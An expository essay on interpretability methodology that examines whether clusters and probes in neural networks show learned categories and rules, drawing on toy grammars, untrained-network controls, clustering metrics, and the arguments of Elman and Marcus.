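Both patterns contain two A tokens and one B token, so counting how many A and B tokens share a string with each context token can't separate M from N. M and N are also equally frequent and equally likely to appear at each position in the string. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that has learned a pattern then learns what surrounds it, treating the pattern as a unit.

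The core strings have a flaw, which is that M and N never occur together. The presence of one would then predict the absence of the other, a direct dependence between the categories that the researchers wanted to exclude. They removed it with a compensation set. Two events are independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. The core makes up 40% of the 800,000 strings, half of it with an M token and half with an N token. The researchers added strings without patterns, in these proportions of the whole dataset:

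| Strings | Share of dataset | Contain M | Contain N |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAA with M | 20% | yes | no |
| ABA with N | 20% | no | yes |
| One M and one N | 16% | yes | yes |
| M only | 4% | yes | no |
| N only | 4% | no | yes |
| Filler only | 36% | no | no |

The probability that a string contains an M token is now 0.20 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.40, and the same holds for N. The probability that it contains both is 0.16, which is 0.40 × 0.40.

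The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer to predict two hidden tokens in each string from the other five. At regular intervals, they extracted a vector for every token from the first layer, before the vector could include any information from the context, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. There were no clusters at the start. By step 4,000, A and B tokens had separated, but M and N tokens shared a cluster. By step 39,200, M and N had separated as well. A smaller and a larger network went through the same stages.

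For the control, the researchers replaced every BAA with ABA, so that M and N tokens appeared with the same pattern. They trained an identical network on this language for 1.5 million steps, 15 times as long as the first. A and B separated again, but M and N stayed in one cluster at every saved stage.

The researchers judged the clusters by eye, from one network of each size. Their second test is more robust because they ran it on a hundred networks of each size and measured the networks' predictions. They took unseen strings and left a blank on each side of "B A". An A belonged in the second blank if the string contained an M token, completing BAA, and in the first if it contained an N token, completing ABA. By the end of training, the networks gave A tokens a probability close to 1 in the correct blank.

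### How much the control language rules out

Since the two languages differ only in the pattern that accompanies M, the comparison is good evidence that the contrast between BAA and ABA caused M and N to separate. The control also rules out a cue that the compensation set introduced. No string contains two M tokens or two N tokens, but 16% contain one of each, so counting which tokens share a string separates M from N without reference to A or B. For example, if the five visible tokens are one M and four U, each blank holds an N with probability 2/7 but can't hold a second M.

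The control language has the same compensation strings, so this cue alone was not enough to separate the categories in the plot. These strings also mean that M and N differ in the control language, although the researchers describe it as having no such difference. Either the network failed to learn the difference in 1.5 million steps, or it learned it in a way that the plot doesn't show.

The researchers go further and conclude that the networks learned something that "cannot be inferred from token statistics alone". That holds only for counts that ignore token order. When an M token comes directly before its pattern, the next token is a B, and when an N token does, the next token is an A. Given how the researchers placed the tokens, this happens in about a fifth of the core strings, so each M token comes directly before a B about 1,600 times in the dataset and never directly before an A.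 The reverse is true for N tokens. A table of next-token counts therefore separates the two categories without representing any pattern.

Replacing BAA with ABA removes this difference along with the difference in patterns, so the control can't show which difference the network used to form the clusters. A stricter compensation set would also balance the ordered counts by including strings with a lone A after an M token and a lone B after an N token, and similar strings for larger distances.

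The test with the blanks gives better support for the idea that the network treats patterns as units. The network has to place an A before or after "B A" depending on a token that may be several places away, so it must combine that context token with the arrangement of the other two. This shows sensitivity to composite patterns. However, a table of which three-token patterns accompany which context tokens contains the same information, so the result doesn't show that the network does more than some form of counting. It also doesn't test a causal rule, because the program that generated the data listed every combination of pattern and context token, and neither causes the other.

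The experiment is less conclusive for A and B, because each A token occurs twice as often as each B token, and this difference in frequency might have helped to separate them.

### When local statistics recover hidden categories

The recovered categories can still be real. If a hidden category shapes the text, grouping tokens by what occurs around them can be the right way to find it. Several theoretical results establish when this works and how much text it requires.

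Sanders and colleagues study an idealised text in which the category of the next token depends only on the category of the current one, and the token itself is a random member of that category. Their method tabulates how often each token follows each other token, keeps the few strongest patterns in the table, and clusters the rows and columns. It then moves each token to the category that makes the observed text most probable. With n distinct tokens and a fixed number of categories, recovering every category without error requires a text of length on the order of n ln n.

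Sanders and colleagues' method can work with far less text than it would take to see every pair of tokens. One example had 300 distinct tokens in three categories and a text about 1,973 tokens long, which could contain only about 2% of the roughly 90,000 possible pairs. The method still classified all but one token correctly, although the example was easy because the text usually stayed within one category for a long time. Sanders and colleagues assumed that the number of categories was known. *Estimating the number of clusters of a Block Markov Chain* (2024) extends the method to find that number from the data.

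By this standard, Wang and colleagues had ample data for their grammar of M, N, P and Q tokens. The grammar has 250 distinct tokens, so n ln n is about 1,380, and its sequences contain 50,000 tokens in all. The exact requirement depends on the grammar, but this should be more than enough data to find the categories by counting alone, which makes finding them an easy task for a network.

There are also texts from which no method can recover the categories. With two categories, this happens when the next token comes from each category exactly in proportion to that category's size, whatever came before. The designer's categories then make no difference to the text.

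Buchholz asks when training can find the classes, in a setting closer to a neural network. Each sample has one token from each of several slots and a label that depends only on the tokens' classes. With N tokens per slot and a small, fixed number of classes, about N ln N random samples are enough in principle to determine the classes. Finding them can be very hard in the worst case, because even deciding whether any assignment of classes fits the samples is NP-complete, so no known fast method works in every case. But he proves that for typical random classes, gradually adjusting the embeddings, as networks do when they learn, brings the members of a class close together given about N² ln² N samples.

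In a simulation with 1,000 tokens in each of three slots, 100,000 samples out of a billion possible combinations were enough to produce visible clusters, far fewer than the N² ln² N samples in the proof. The proof covers only a limited type of prediction function, short embeddings and data without noise, and it doesn't guarantee that different classes end up far apart.

These results concern categories of single tokens. Human languages also have categories of phrases, and a parser has to work out where each phrase begins and ends. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) extends the theory to such cases. In its grammars, each sentence starts as one root symbol, which expands into two or three hidden symbols. Each of those expands in turn, and after a fixed number of levels the symbols are the visible tokens.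 The network receives only the tokens and has to identify the root.

Single tokens aren't always enough to identify a hidden symbol. Suppose the hidden symbol X becomes "a b" or "c d" with equal probability, and Y becomes "a d" or "c b" with equal probability. Each of the four tokens is equally common under X and Y, but each pair occurs under only one of them. If sentences with X tend to have a different root from sentences with Y, then "a b" and "c d" both correlate with the first root, while "a d" and "c b" correlate with the second. Grouping pairs by how they correlate with the root therefore recovers X and Y.

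Parley and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. For every pair of adjacent tokens, measure how its presence changes the probability of each root.
2. Group the pairs that change those probabilities in the same direction. Each group corresponds to one hidden symbol.
3. Do the same for triples, after subtracting the effect of any pairs inside them. Otherwise "a b c" could look like a unit merely because "a b" is one.
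4. Mark where each hidden symbol could occur in the sentences, and repeat the procedure one level up.

The theory predicts how many training sentences this takes. Let v be the number of symbols at each level, m₂ and m₃ the number of pairs and triples that each hidden symbol can produce, and L the number of levels. If pairs and triples are equally likely, the requirement grows in proportion to

v · m₃ · (8m₂)^(L−1).

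The number of possible parse trees grows exponentially with sentence length, but the amount of training data needed grows only as a power of the length. The researchers trained convolutional networks, which scan a sequence with small filters, and transformers on grammars of different sizes. When they divided the number of training sentences by the predicted requirement, the learning curves for different vocabularies overlapped. In one series with convolutional networks and three levels, the requirement grew as the fifth power of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary required 32 times as much data.

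This is the best theoretical case for taking clusters seriously. To find the higher categories in such a grammar, a network has to group the pairs and triples of tokens first and then use those groups to find the next level. A table of neighbouring tokens isn't enough. Clusters that match the higher symbols would be evidence that the network has recovered part of the hidden structure, and the theory predicts how much data it should need before those clusters appear.

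The match with theory is still indirect. Parley and colleagues analyse their own procedure, not the training of a network, so the agreement in data requirements suggests a similar mechanism but does not prove one. All their grammars have a fixed depth, and the networks learned from labelled roots. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) develops a version of the theory for predicting a missing last token, in which more data makes weaker, longer-range correlations measurable and so reveals higher levels. That version assumes that every hidden symbol expands into the same number of parts, so the network does not have to infer where phrases begin.

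Both theories also assume rules drawn at random, which nearly always produce usable correlations. Parley and colleagues note that if a designer chooses the rules to remove those correlations, learning becomes virtually impossible for long sequences, even though the hidden categories still generate every sentence.

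## Clusters that come from the architecture or the analysis

The clusters discussed so far come from the text, either from its rule or from an accident of its layout. But a network's vectors can also form groups before training, and some methods of analysis produce groups even when the vectors have none. In both cases, the plot or tree can look just like one from a network that has learned the categories.

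### Random networks that sort strings

Kolen (1994) demonstrated the first problem in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, using a recurrent network that he never trained. He used the Reber grammar, a set of rules for letter strings from psychology experiments on implicit learning. At each point in a string, the grammar is in one of a few states, and that state determines which letters can come next. Kolen gave the network two hidden units so that he could plot its hidden states, and he drew its weights at random. He ran every Reber string of up to eight letters through the network and clustered the resulting hidden states.

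Strings with the same last two letters clustered together. According to Kolen, those two letters determine the grammar's state, so each small branch of the tree corresponded to one grammatical state, although the network had learned nothing about the grammar. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had earlier published a tree from an untrained network, which grouped strings by their most recent letter, but they later attributed such clusters to training. Kolen disagreed and concluded that the best-known "discovery" of recurrent networks doesn't depend on training.

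That conclusion is a little too strong. Kolen's tree sorts strings by their last letter first, so strings ending in "T X" are close to strings ending in "X X", even though the grammar is in a different state after each. The network still has to learn which regions belong to which state, and Kolen accepts that training must arrange the clusters so that a single output layer can read them. His random weights were also larger than the small values training usually starts from. In the earlier untrained tree, only the last letter mattered. Kolen suggests that much of a network's training time goes into becoming able to separate longer histories.

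### Why shared endings bring states together

The effect is easy to see in a network with one hidden unit, whose state x is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the token a changes x to 0.4x and the token b changes it to 0.4x + 0.6. After a, the state must be between 0 and 0.4, and after b it must be between 0.6 and 1. Each of these ranges also divides in two:

| Last two tokens | Range of the state |
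|---|---|
| a a | 0 to 0.16 |
| b a | 0.24 to 0.40 |
| a b | 0.60 to 0.76 |
| b b | 0.84 to 1 |

The gaps appear because each token shrinks the whole range and moves it to a different place. A clustering algorithm would find two clusters with two subclusters each, whatever text the network had processed.

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the general argument. Let f_a(x) be the network's new state after it reads token a in state x. Suppose there is a number C below 1 such that, for every token a and any two states x and y,

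|f_a(x) − f_a(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|.

When two histories end in the same r tokens, their states just before those tokens are at most D apart, where D is the largest distance the state space allows. Each shared token multiplies the distance between the states by at most C, so after all r tokens they are at most C^r · D apart.

For N hidden units with values between 0 and 1, D is √N, so 16 units give D = 4. With C = 0.5, the states for any two histories that share their last five tokens are within 4 × 0.5⁵ = 0.125 of each other, and sharing the last ten brings them within 0.004. This is only an upper limit on distance, so histories with different endings may also end up close together. They form separate clusters when the tokens also move the states to places that don't overlap, as a and b do above.

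Small starting weights normally make C less than 1. Tiňo and colleagues used hidden units with an S-shaped response whose slope is never more than 1/4, so C is at most a quarter of the largest factor by which the recurrent weights can stretch a vector. They drew the starting weights from the range −0.5 to 0.5. For 16 units, that largest factor is typically between 2 and 2.4, which gives a C between about 0.5 and 0.6.

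They then measured how well these ready-made clusters predict the next symbol. They ran a training sequence through an untrained network, grouped its states with k-means, counted which symbols followed each cluster, and used the counts to make predictions on new data. The score is a penalty per symbol, scaled so that guessing evenly among the four symbols scores 1 and perfect prediction scores 0.

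On a sequence recorded from a laser with chaotic output, clusters from untrained networks scored 0.17 on average and fully trained networks scored 0.14, where lower is better. Random weights and counting therefore gave about 97% of the improvement over guessing that training gave. The best model that only looked up recent symbols, using longer histories where it had seen more of them, scored 0.20.

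The other test used strings in which the second half mirrors the first, with a 3 for each 1 and a 4 for each 2, as in "1 2 4 3". To predict the second half, a network has to remember the whole first half, however long it is. The clusters from untrained networks scored 0.68 and the trained networks scored 0.52, where lower is better and the best possible score was 0.477. So training made a large difference when recent symbols were not enough to predict the next one.

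Kolen took clusters in untrained networks as a reason to stop interpreting clusters. Tiňo and colleagues conclude that the clusters are meaningful, which fits their results better. Each cluster groups histories with similar recent symbols, and these histories often have similar next symbols. But experimenters can credit training only with what the network does beyond both the same network before training and a model that looks up recent symbols.

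Given this bound, the untrained control should fail on a grammar whose latent category depends on whether the number of `a` tokens so far is even or odd. Two long histories can share their last ten tokens but differ in parity. A network with C = 0.5 and 16 units must put them within 0.004 of each other, so clusters that separate them would be good evidence that training had changed the network.

### Transformers need their own control

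This derivation doesn't carry over to transformers. A recurrent network applies the same kind of shrinking step once for every token. A transformer passes all the tokens through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer lets a token's vector draw directly on earlier tokens, however far back.

An untrained transformer can still produce clusters in a different way. Suppose one layer with random weights adds to each token's vector the plain average of all the vectors so far, including its own. Let the eight tokens of the running example start with perpendicular vectors of length 1, so that none is closer to its category partner than to any other token. If an analyst averages each token's states over its occurrences, n1 is 2.12 from n2 and 2.18 from q1, because the averaged states of n1 and n2 both contain a small part of m1 and m2. The N and Q pairs therefore already cluster, through the same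 averaging effect that Plate pointed out to Elman, but the M and P pairs do not, because those tokens come first and have no earlier vectors to average in.

*transformers resist their own architecture*, a LessWrong post on experiments with the language model GPT-2, argues that the transformer design pushes tokens into clusters as they pass through the layers, and eventually towards a single point. According to the post, training counteracts this clustering, so an untrained transformer could have tighter clusters than a trained one. A control for a given layer therefore has to use the same layer of the untrained network, with the same inputs, averaging and clustering method.

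### When the untrained network does as well

Many recent controls use probes instead of clusters. A probe is a small model, often a weighted sum, that an analyst trains to predict a property from another model's hidden states. Its score is often R², the share of the property's variation that the probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) studied a network that designs molecules by choosing a sequence of chemical reactions and had been rewarded for drug-like results. Linear probes predicted chemical properties from the network's internal vectors for 32,054 molecules, with an R² of 0.586 for drug-likeness. Repeating the analysis on the same network with random weights gave an R² of 0.581. Across all the properties tested, training raised R² by at most 0.036, and for molecular size the untrained network did slightly better.

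The comparison used only one set of random weights, so the small differences are uncertain, though another set would be unlikely to turn a gap of 0.005 into a large one. Training certainly had an effect, because the trained network generates good molecules and the untrained one can't, but the probes could not detect that effect. Every property tested can be calculated from the molecule's structure, which is the network's input, and even random layers pass on much of that structure.

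The problem also affects sparse autoencoders, the networks that break hidden states down into separate features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores of how interpretable these features are do not separate trained transformers from random ones. A feature that looks clean and easy to name is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the language model learned it.

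An experimenter can also randomise only part of a network to find out where the structure comes from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states for their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The researchers randomised the layers in 100 copies of the model but kept its trained embeddings. The random layers made the locations harder to predict, but R² was still about 0.38 at the last layer, so the embeddings already contained some of the geographic information. The locations were slightly easier to predict from the trained layers than from the random ones. This comparison measures what the trained layers added to the embeddings, whereas a comparison with a completely random network would measure what all the training added.

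Finding the same structure in several networks doesn't replace an untrained control. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 trained vision models with untrained versions of 79 architectures. The untrained networks shared far more dimensions with one another than chance would predict. Two networks can agree because they learned the same thing, or because they have similar designs and were given the same pictures. Training still had a clear effect. When the models were used to predict activity in a visual area of the macaque brain, the mean correlation with the recordings was 0.355 for trained models and 0.162 for untrained ones.

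### When training does matter

In other experiments, untrained networks show almost none of the structure found in trained ones. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (*The Signs Were Always There*, 2026) looked for 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, in four language models. They fed in words one at a time and recorded only whether each number in the hidden state was positive or negative. A concept counted as detectable if the sign of at least one of these numbers distinguished its words from the rest of the vocabulary well enough. They detected all 175 concepts in three of the models, and 168 of the 171 they could test in the fourth. When the models had random weights, they detected between 0 and 11.

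The same researchers also noticed a banded, diamond-shaped pattern when they plotted all the numbers in a hidden state across layers. The pattern appeared with random weights too, and training changed only its finer details. So some of the structure in a model can come from its design and some from training.

A random network can preserve a molecule's structure because that structure is in the input. When a network receives the isolated words "dog" and "cat" as arbitrary symbols, nothing in the input connects them, so only training can bring them together. Similarly, in a toy grammar, nothing makes the random embeddings for m1 and m2 close. The absence of clusters at the start of Wang and colleagues' experiment with BAA and ABA is therefore some evidence that any later clusters came from training. Hidden states that include context are more like the molecules, because the input includes the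 neighbouring tokens, so the control is essential for them.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that the answer can depend on the measure. In a simulation, they applied a fixed, complicated transformation to two numbers and passed the result through networks of different widths. A linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide, because a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any smooth quantity.

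They also measured the reverse: how much of the variation in the network's vectors the two hidden numbers could predict. At a width of 1,024, this reverse R² was about 0.2 for random networks, 0.78 after ordinary training, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. The two numbers therefore dominated the vectors in the trained networks, while in the random networks they could be recovered but were unrelated to most of the variation. Clusters depend on what dominates the distances between vectors, and a probe can succeed using information that hardly affects those distances.

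They then tested real vision models on drawn scenes containing four people and two animals. A probe on the summary vector of one model, DINOv3, predicted the figures' positions with an R² of 0.88, against 0.33 for the same design with random weights. Part of that gap came from the probe's settings, since tuning the probe raised the random network's score to 0.66. Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. Training clearly mattered, but the positions made up a small part of what the vectors contained. On two standard sets of simpler images, the trained model did better with the ordinary probe and worse in the reverse direction, so neither measure is enough by itself.

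A related control comes from *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), which examines how language models represent the task that an instruction describes. Linear probes distinguished the tasks with more than 98% accuracy both in fully trained models and in base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The separation therefore can't originate in instruction training, though it might come from earlier training.

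### Scoring the match

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one requires a measure of how well clusters match categories. The simplest is purity, which is the number of tokens each cluster has from its most common category, summed over clusters and divided by the total number of tokens. The next-token profiles of the eight-token grammar gave the clusters {m1, m2}, {p1, p2} and {n1, n2, q1, q2}. The counts are 2, 2 and 2, so purity is 6/8 = 0.75.

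Purity scores tend to be higher when clusters are smaller. If every token has its own cluster, each cluster is pure and the score is 1, even though no tokens have been grouped together.

The adjusted Rand index avoids this by looking at pairs of tokens. Let T be the number of possible pairs, A the number of pairs in the same category, B the number in the same cluster, and S the number that share both. If the clusters had nothing to do with the categories, S would on average be E = A · B / T. The index is

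(S − E) / (½(A + B) − E).

The index is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random clusters of the same sizes. Eight tokens make 28 pairs, and 4 of these share a category. The three clusters above contain 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 pairs, including all 4 that share a category. So E = 4 × 8 / 28 = 1.14, and the index is (4 − 1.14) / (6 − 1.14) = 0.59.

| Clusters | Purity | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
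| The four true pairs | 1 | 1 |
| {m}, {p}, {n, q} | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| {m, p}, {n, q} | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| {m1, p1}, {m2, p2}, {n1, q1}, {n2, q2} | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| One cluster per token | 1 | 0 |
| Everything in one cluster | 0.25 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows have the same purity, but the third keeps every category together and the fourth splits all of them.

Both scores need to be compared with chance. There are 105 ways to divide eight tokens into four pairs, so a random pairing has a 1 in 105 chance of being perfect. But 45 of the 105 pairings get at least one pair right, and the average purity is 0.57, so a reported purity of 0.6 for such a small grammar is barely above chance.

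### Why beating chance doesn't show learning

Researchers usually find the chance level by shuffling the category labels among the tokens many times and recomputing the score. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the vectors have some relation to the categories. That relation might come from training, but it might also come from the averaging, the layout of the input or the shrinking steps of a recurrent network. The test can't distinguish these sources because shuffling changes only the labels.

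In the molecule experiment, A S and colleagues shuffled the labels for properties such as the presence of a halogen, and their probes' scores fell to chance. With the real labels, the probes scored far above chance, and they did as well on the untrained network as on the trained one.

The eight-token grammar shows how misleading the wrong chance level can be. Suppose an untrained network already puts n1 with n2 and q1 with q2, as the simple transformer above does, and the analyst sorts the tokens into four pairs. The other four tokens can be paired in only three ways, so if none is favoured, the untrained network has a one in three chance of a perfect score. A baseline of shuffled labels would put that chance at one in 105.

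A better test is to run the whole analysis on many untrained networks with different random weights and measure how often they score as well as the trained one. This is still necessary with larger grammars. With 250 tokens in five categories, a perfect match would not happen by luck, but a cause other than training could still produce one every time.

### Choices that can create or hide clusters

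An analyst must choose a layer, a distance measure, a clustering algorithm and usually a number of clusters before scoring the result. The choice of layer alone can determine whether the eight-token grammar appears to have three or four categories.

When vectors differ in length, the choice of distance measure can change the clusters. Suppose m1 = (8, 2), m2 = (4, 1), p1 = (4, −1) and p2 = (8, −2). In ordinary distance, m2 is 2 from p1 but 4.12 from m1, and a clustering algorithm returns {m2, p1} and {m1, p2}. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so m1 and m2 count as identical, as do p1 and p2, and the clusters match the categories m and p. Neither grouping is wrong, but ordinary distance also reflects length. If common tokens happened to have longer vectors, clustering by ordinary distance would group tokens by frequency.

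Trying many combinations and reporting the best one makes a lucky match much more likely. Twelve layers, two distance measures and three algorithms give 72 analyses. If each had an independent 1 in 105 chance of a perfect pairing, the probability of at least one would be about 50%. Analyses of the same network overlap, so the true figure would be lower. An experimenter who picks the layer after seeing the scores should still test that layer on a newly trained network.

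K-means always returns as many clusters as the analyst asks for, even if the data have no separate groups. For example, if points are spread evenly along a line, two clusters split the line at the middle and reduce the average squared distance to the cluster centre by 75%, although there is no gap between the two halves. An algorithm that can leave points unassigned, like the one Quigley used, can avoid this, but its settings still determine how close points must be to count as a group.

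Two-dimensional plots can hide groups or make unrelated points appear close together. *Patches of Nonlinearity* did not find the task clusters in its own low-dimensional plots, and suggests that the plots may have missed a separation that exists in the full vectors. When Kutluozen and colleagues plotted their random network along its two directions of greatest variation, the square of hidden values appeared folded over on itself, so that distant parts overlapped.

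A plot can exaggerate groups too, especially if the method uses the category labels to choose the projection. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, looks for the directions that best separate groups named in advance. If eight tokens have random embeddings of 16 numbers each, the embeddings are almost certainly linearly independent, so the analyst can find a two-dimensional projection that puts each token at any chosen point. One projection could place m1 on top of m2, and another could place it on top of q2. Such a plot is evidence of clusters only if it also separates tokens that weren't used to choose the projection.

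Choosing labels after seeing the clusters is a subtler version of the same mistake. There are 35 ways to split the eight tokens into two groups of four, and an analyst could name at least three of them: openers against closers, one type of sequence against the other, and tokens numbered 1 against tokens numbered 2. A random split of this kind therefore has at least a 3 in 35 chance (about 9%) of looking meaningful. Real words can be described in many more ways, so almost any group of them will fit some description. Writing down the expected categories before looking at the vectors prevents this.

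### A test against known automata

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues tested how far clusters of hidden states can be trusted, using cases where the correct grouping is known (*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, 2023). They trained four types of recurrent network on 59 artificial languages and kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate. Each language was defined by a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. The researchers then ran the same strings through each network and its automaton, and labelled each hidden state with the automaton's state at that moment.

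Their ambiguity score measures how mixed each cluster is. It is 0 if all the vectors in a cluster share one automaton state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the states. In the eight-token grammar, with categories in place of automaton states, the cluster {n1, n2, q1, q2} would have an ambiguity of 0.5, and the average over all tokens would be 0.25.

A linear classifier given the correct labels separated the automaton states perfectly in 91% of the networks, so the information was almost always there. Finding it without labels was harder. With eight times as many clusters as states, k-means gave perfectly unambiguous clusters in 58% of the networks. The average ambiguity was only 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. The median ambiguity was low only when there were at least four times as many clusters as states.

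Mean shift, an algorithm that looks for peaks in the density of the points, seemed to do even better. In its finest setting it was perfect for 1,331 of the 1,350 networks. But it sometimes produced about 1,500 clusters for 2,500 vectors, so many clusters must have contained only one or two. Purity is again a flawed measure here, because a cluster of one vector is always pure, and the researchers say that this weakens their result.

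A network can follow a grammar correctly and still form several clusters for each state. Muškardin and colleagues also describe how to set a recurrent network's weights by hand so that it follows an automaton exactly. Its hidden states form a separate cluster for each combination of automaton state and input symbol. An analyst who expected one cluster per state would wrongly conclude that this network had missed the grammar. For trained networks with perfect clusters, the researchers built an automaton from the clusters, merged the states that behaved alike, and got a result that matched the original automaton.

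Muškardin and colleagues also found that ambiguity fell as accuracy rose during training, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96 for the three types of network they plotted. Kolen's random clusters can't explain that trend, since the architecture stayed the same throughout. So training brought the clusters closer to the automaton's states, even if some of the agreement was there from the start. Because clusterings with a usable number of clusters sometimes matched those states poorly, they advise against relying on clusters alone in safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving.

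## From a category to a rule: new combinations and new symbols

If training produces clusters that match the latent categories exactly, the network treats m1 and m2 alike, which is enough for it to have the category M. A category rule adds a connection between categories, such as "an N follows an M". A variable rule connects individual tokens, whatever they are, as in "the third token repeats the first".

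A network can learn categories without learning a category rule. For example, it can separate M from P using only the marker tokens that come before them, even when N and Q tokens follow both equally often.

Categories differ from variable rules, as we can see by adding a third token to each of the eight sequences that repeats the first, giving m1 n1 m1, m1 n2 m1, and so on up to p2 q2 p2. In a long stream of these sequences, next-token counts separate all four categories. But the counts would be the same if the third token were a random member of the first token's category, so that m1 n1 m2 was as common as m1 n1 m1. Clusters made from these counts therefore don't reflect the repetition.

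Very tight clusters can even interfere with a variable rule. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, points out that if "cats" and "dogs" produce identical hidden states, a network can't recover which was the subject. A network can apply "an N follows an M" without distinguishing m1 from m2, but it must distinguish them to predict which one will recur.

### Four tests of increasing strength

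A test for rules needs sequences that the network hasn't seen, and some kinds of novelty are much more demanding than others. The table compares three idealised learners on the repeating grammar: a lookup table that has stored the training sequences, a category-level predictor that knows an M follows "M N" but not which M, and a variable-level rule that copies the opening token.

| Test | Lookup table | Category-level predictor | Variable-level rule |
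|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out combination: m2 n2 _ | no entry | m1 or m2 | m2 |
| Familiar token in a new position: m2 n1 _, where m2 never came third in training | no entry with a third token | m1 or m2 | m2 |
| New symbol: z n1 _ | no entry | m1 or m2 | z |
| Longer sequence: m2 n1 n2 _ | no entry | m1 or m2, if it remembers the opening category | m2, if the rule is "the last token repeats the first" |

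For the second test, the experimenter cuts every training sequence that opens with m2 after two tokens.

Passing the test on a held-out combination is weaker evidence of a general rule than it seems, because a network could instead learn four separate facts, one for each opening token: if m1 comes first, it also comes third, and likewise for m2, p1 and p2. The network would learn the fact about m2 from m2 n1 m2, which is enough to pass the test on m2 n2. It would fail if m2 had never come third in training, or if the opening token were new.

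Longer sequences are also hard to interpret, because three-token training sequences can fit two rules equally well. The last token may repeat the first, or each token after the second may repeat the one two places back. After m2 n1 n2, the first rule gives m2 and the second gives n1. A network that answers n1 may therefore have learned a variable rule other than the one the experimenter intended. The experimenter has to decide in advance which answers count as failures.

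### Elman's "zog"

In 1990, Elman tested his network on a new symbol, the invented word "zog", whose input pattern had not occurred in training. He generated 10,000 new sentences with "zog" in every place where "man" could have occurred, and repeated his cluster analysis without further training. "Zog" clustered with the human nouns, where "man" had been. Elman compared this to how people guess an unfamiliar word's meaning from its place in a sentence.

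The network had learned nothing about "zog" itself. It learned by backpropagation, which adjusts each weight in proportion to the activity of the unit that feeds it. "Zog" presumably used one of the two spare inputs, which were off throughout training, so the weights from that input still had their random starting values. Any similarity between the hidden states for "zog" and "man" came from the copy of the previous hidden state, because "zog" replaced "man" and so followed the same kinds of words.

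The device that passed Plate's check without any training also passes this test, even though it can't learn. When a new token z replaces n1 throughout the eight-token stream, z's average over its occurrences is 1.41 from n2, 1.48 from every opener and 1.50 from q1 and q2, so z clusters with n2, as n1 did. This is the averaging problem that Plate raised, and Elman reports his check on individual occurrences only for the trained words.

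Running the same test on the network before training would show how much of the result depends on learning. A second control would put a familiar word where it doesn't belong, such as "cookie" wherever "man" could occur. If the states for "cookie" also clustered with the human nouns, their position in the tree would reflect the surrounding words more than the word itself.

The best control would test what the network predicts after "zog". At the start of a sentence, the preceding words carry almost no information about which noun is coming, as Elman notes. The experimenter could first give the network "woman chase zog", which in this grammar is possible only if "zog" is human, and then start a new sentence with "zog". Only human nouns can come before "think" and "sleep", so a learner that had put "zog" in the human category would now expect those verbs more strongly than it did before seeing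 "woman chase zog". Elman's frozen network couldn't store the information in its weights, so to do this it would have to carry the information across the sentence boundary in its hidden state.

The zog result is still evidence that the network learned a category rule over familiar words. After "woman chase", the trained network predicts a human noun, and an unknown input doesn't erase that prediction. But the network could make the prediction from the familiar words alone, so the result isn't evidence that it added zog to the category.

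### Marcus's argument about untrained inputs

In a 1998 paper, Marcus examines what such networks can do with new inputs in general. He defines a network's training space by the values its input features took during training. A new combination of familiar values falls inside this space, while an input with a value that never occurred falls outside it. With one-hot inputs, every new word falls outside because it turns on a unit that was always off during training.

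Marcus trained networks to copy strings of ten binary digits. When he used all 1,024 strings, the network learned the task easily. When he used only even numbers, so that the last digit was always 0, the network also answered 0 for the last digit of odd numbers. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, or the number of hidden units or layers didn't help. Marcus concedes that the network's answer is a reasonable induction, since no training string ended in 1, but he objects that people, at least those he asked informally, copy the whole string.

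He also trained an Elman-style network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". It never predicted "blicket". Depending on its random starting weights, it predicted "rose" or "tulip" in some runs and predicted no word strongly in others.

The explanation lies in the formula for changing a weight. For the weight from unit a to output unit j,

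change = learning rate × error signal of j × activity of a,

where the error signal is (target of j − activity of j) × activity of j × (1 − activity of j).

If unit a is off, the weight change is zero, so a network learns nothing about an input it never receives. The formula also doesn't refer to any other output unit, so learning to turn on "rose" after "a rose is a" has no effect on the weights that feed directly into "blicket". Those weights change only in the wrong direction. If the output for "blicket" starts at 0.5 and its target is always 0, its error signal is (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125, and each step pushes the output further down. Training on 999 words would still leave the network unable to complete the sentence for the thousandth.

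Marcus accepts that these networks can generalise over categories. In another simulation, the training sentences said that John and Bill each loved both Mary and Susan. When the network then received "John blickets", with a new verb, it activated "Mary" and "Susan" to about 0.70 each. But when Marcus continued training on "John blickets Susan" alone, the activation of "Mary" fell. He argues that people who hear that sentence more often become no less willing to accept "John blickets Mary".

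This second stage suggests extending tests with held-out combinations by teaching the network something new about one member of a category and checking whether it carries over to the others. If m1 and m2 have merely acquired similar weights from similar data, further training on m1 alone may not change the network's predictions for m2. A network that applied a single rule to the category would change its predictions for both.

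### How a network filled a gap, then withdrew

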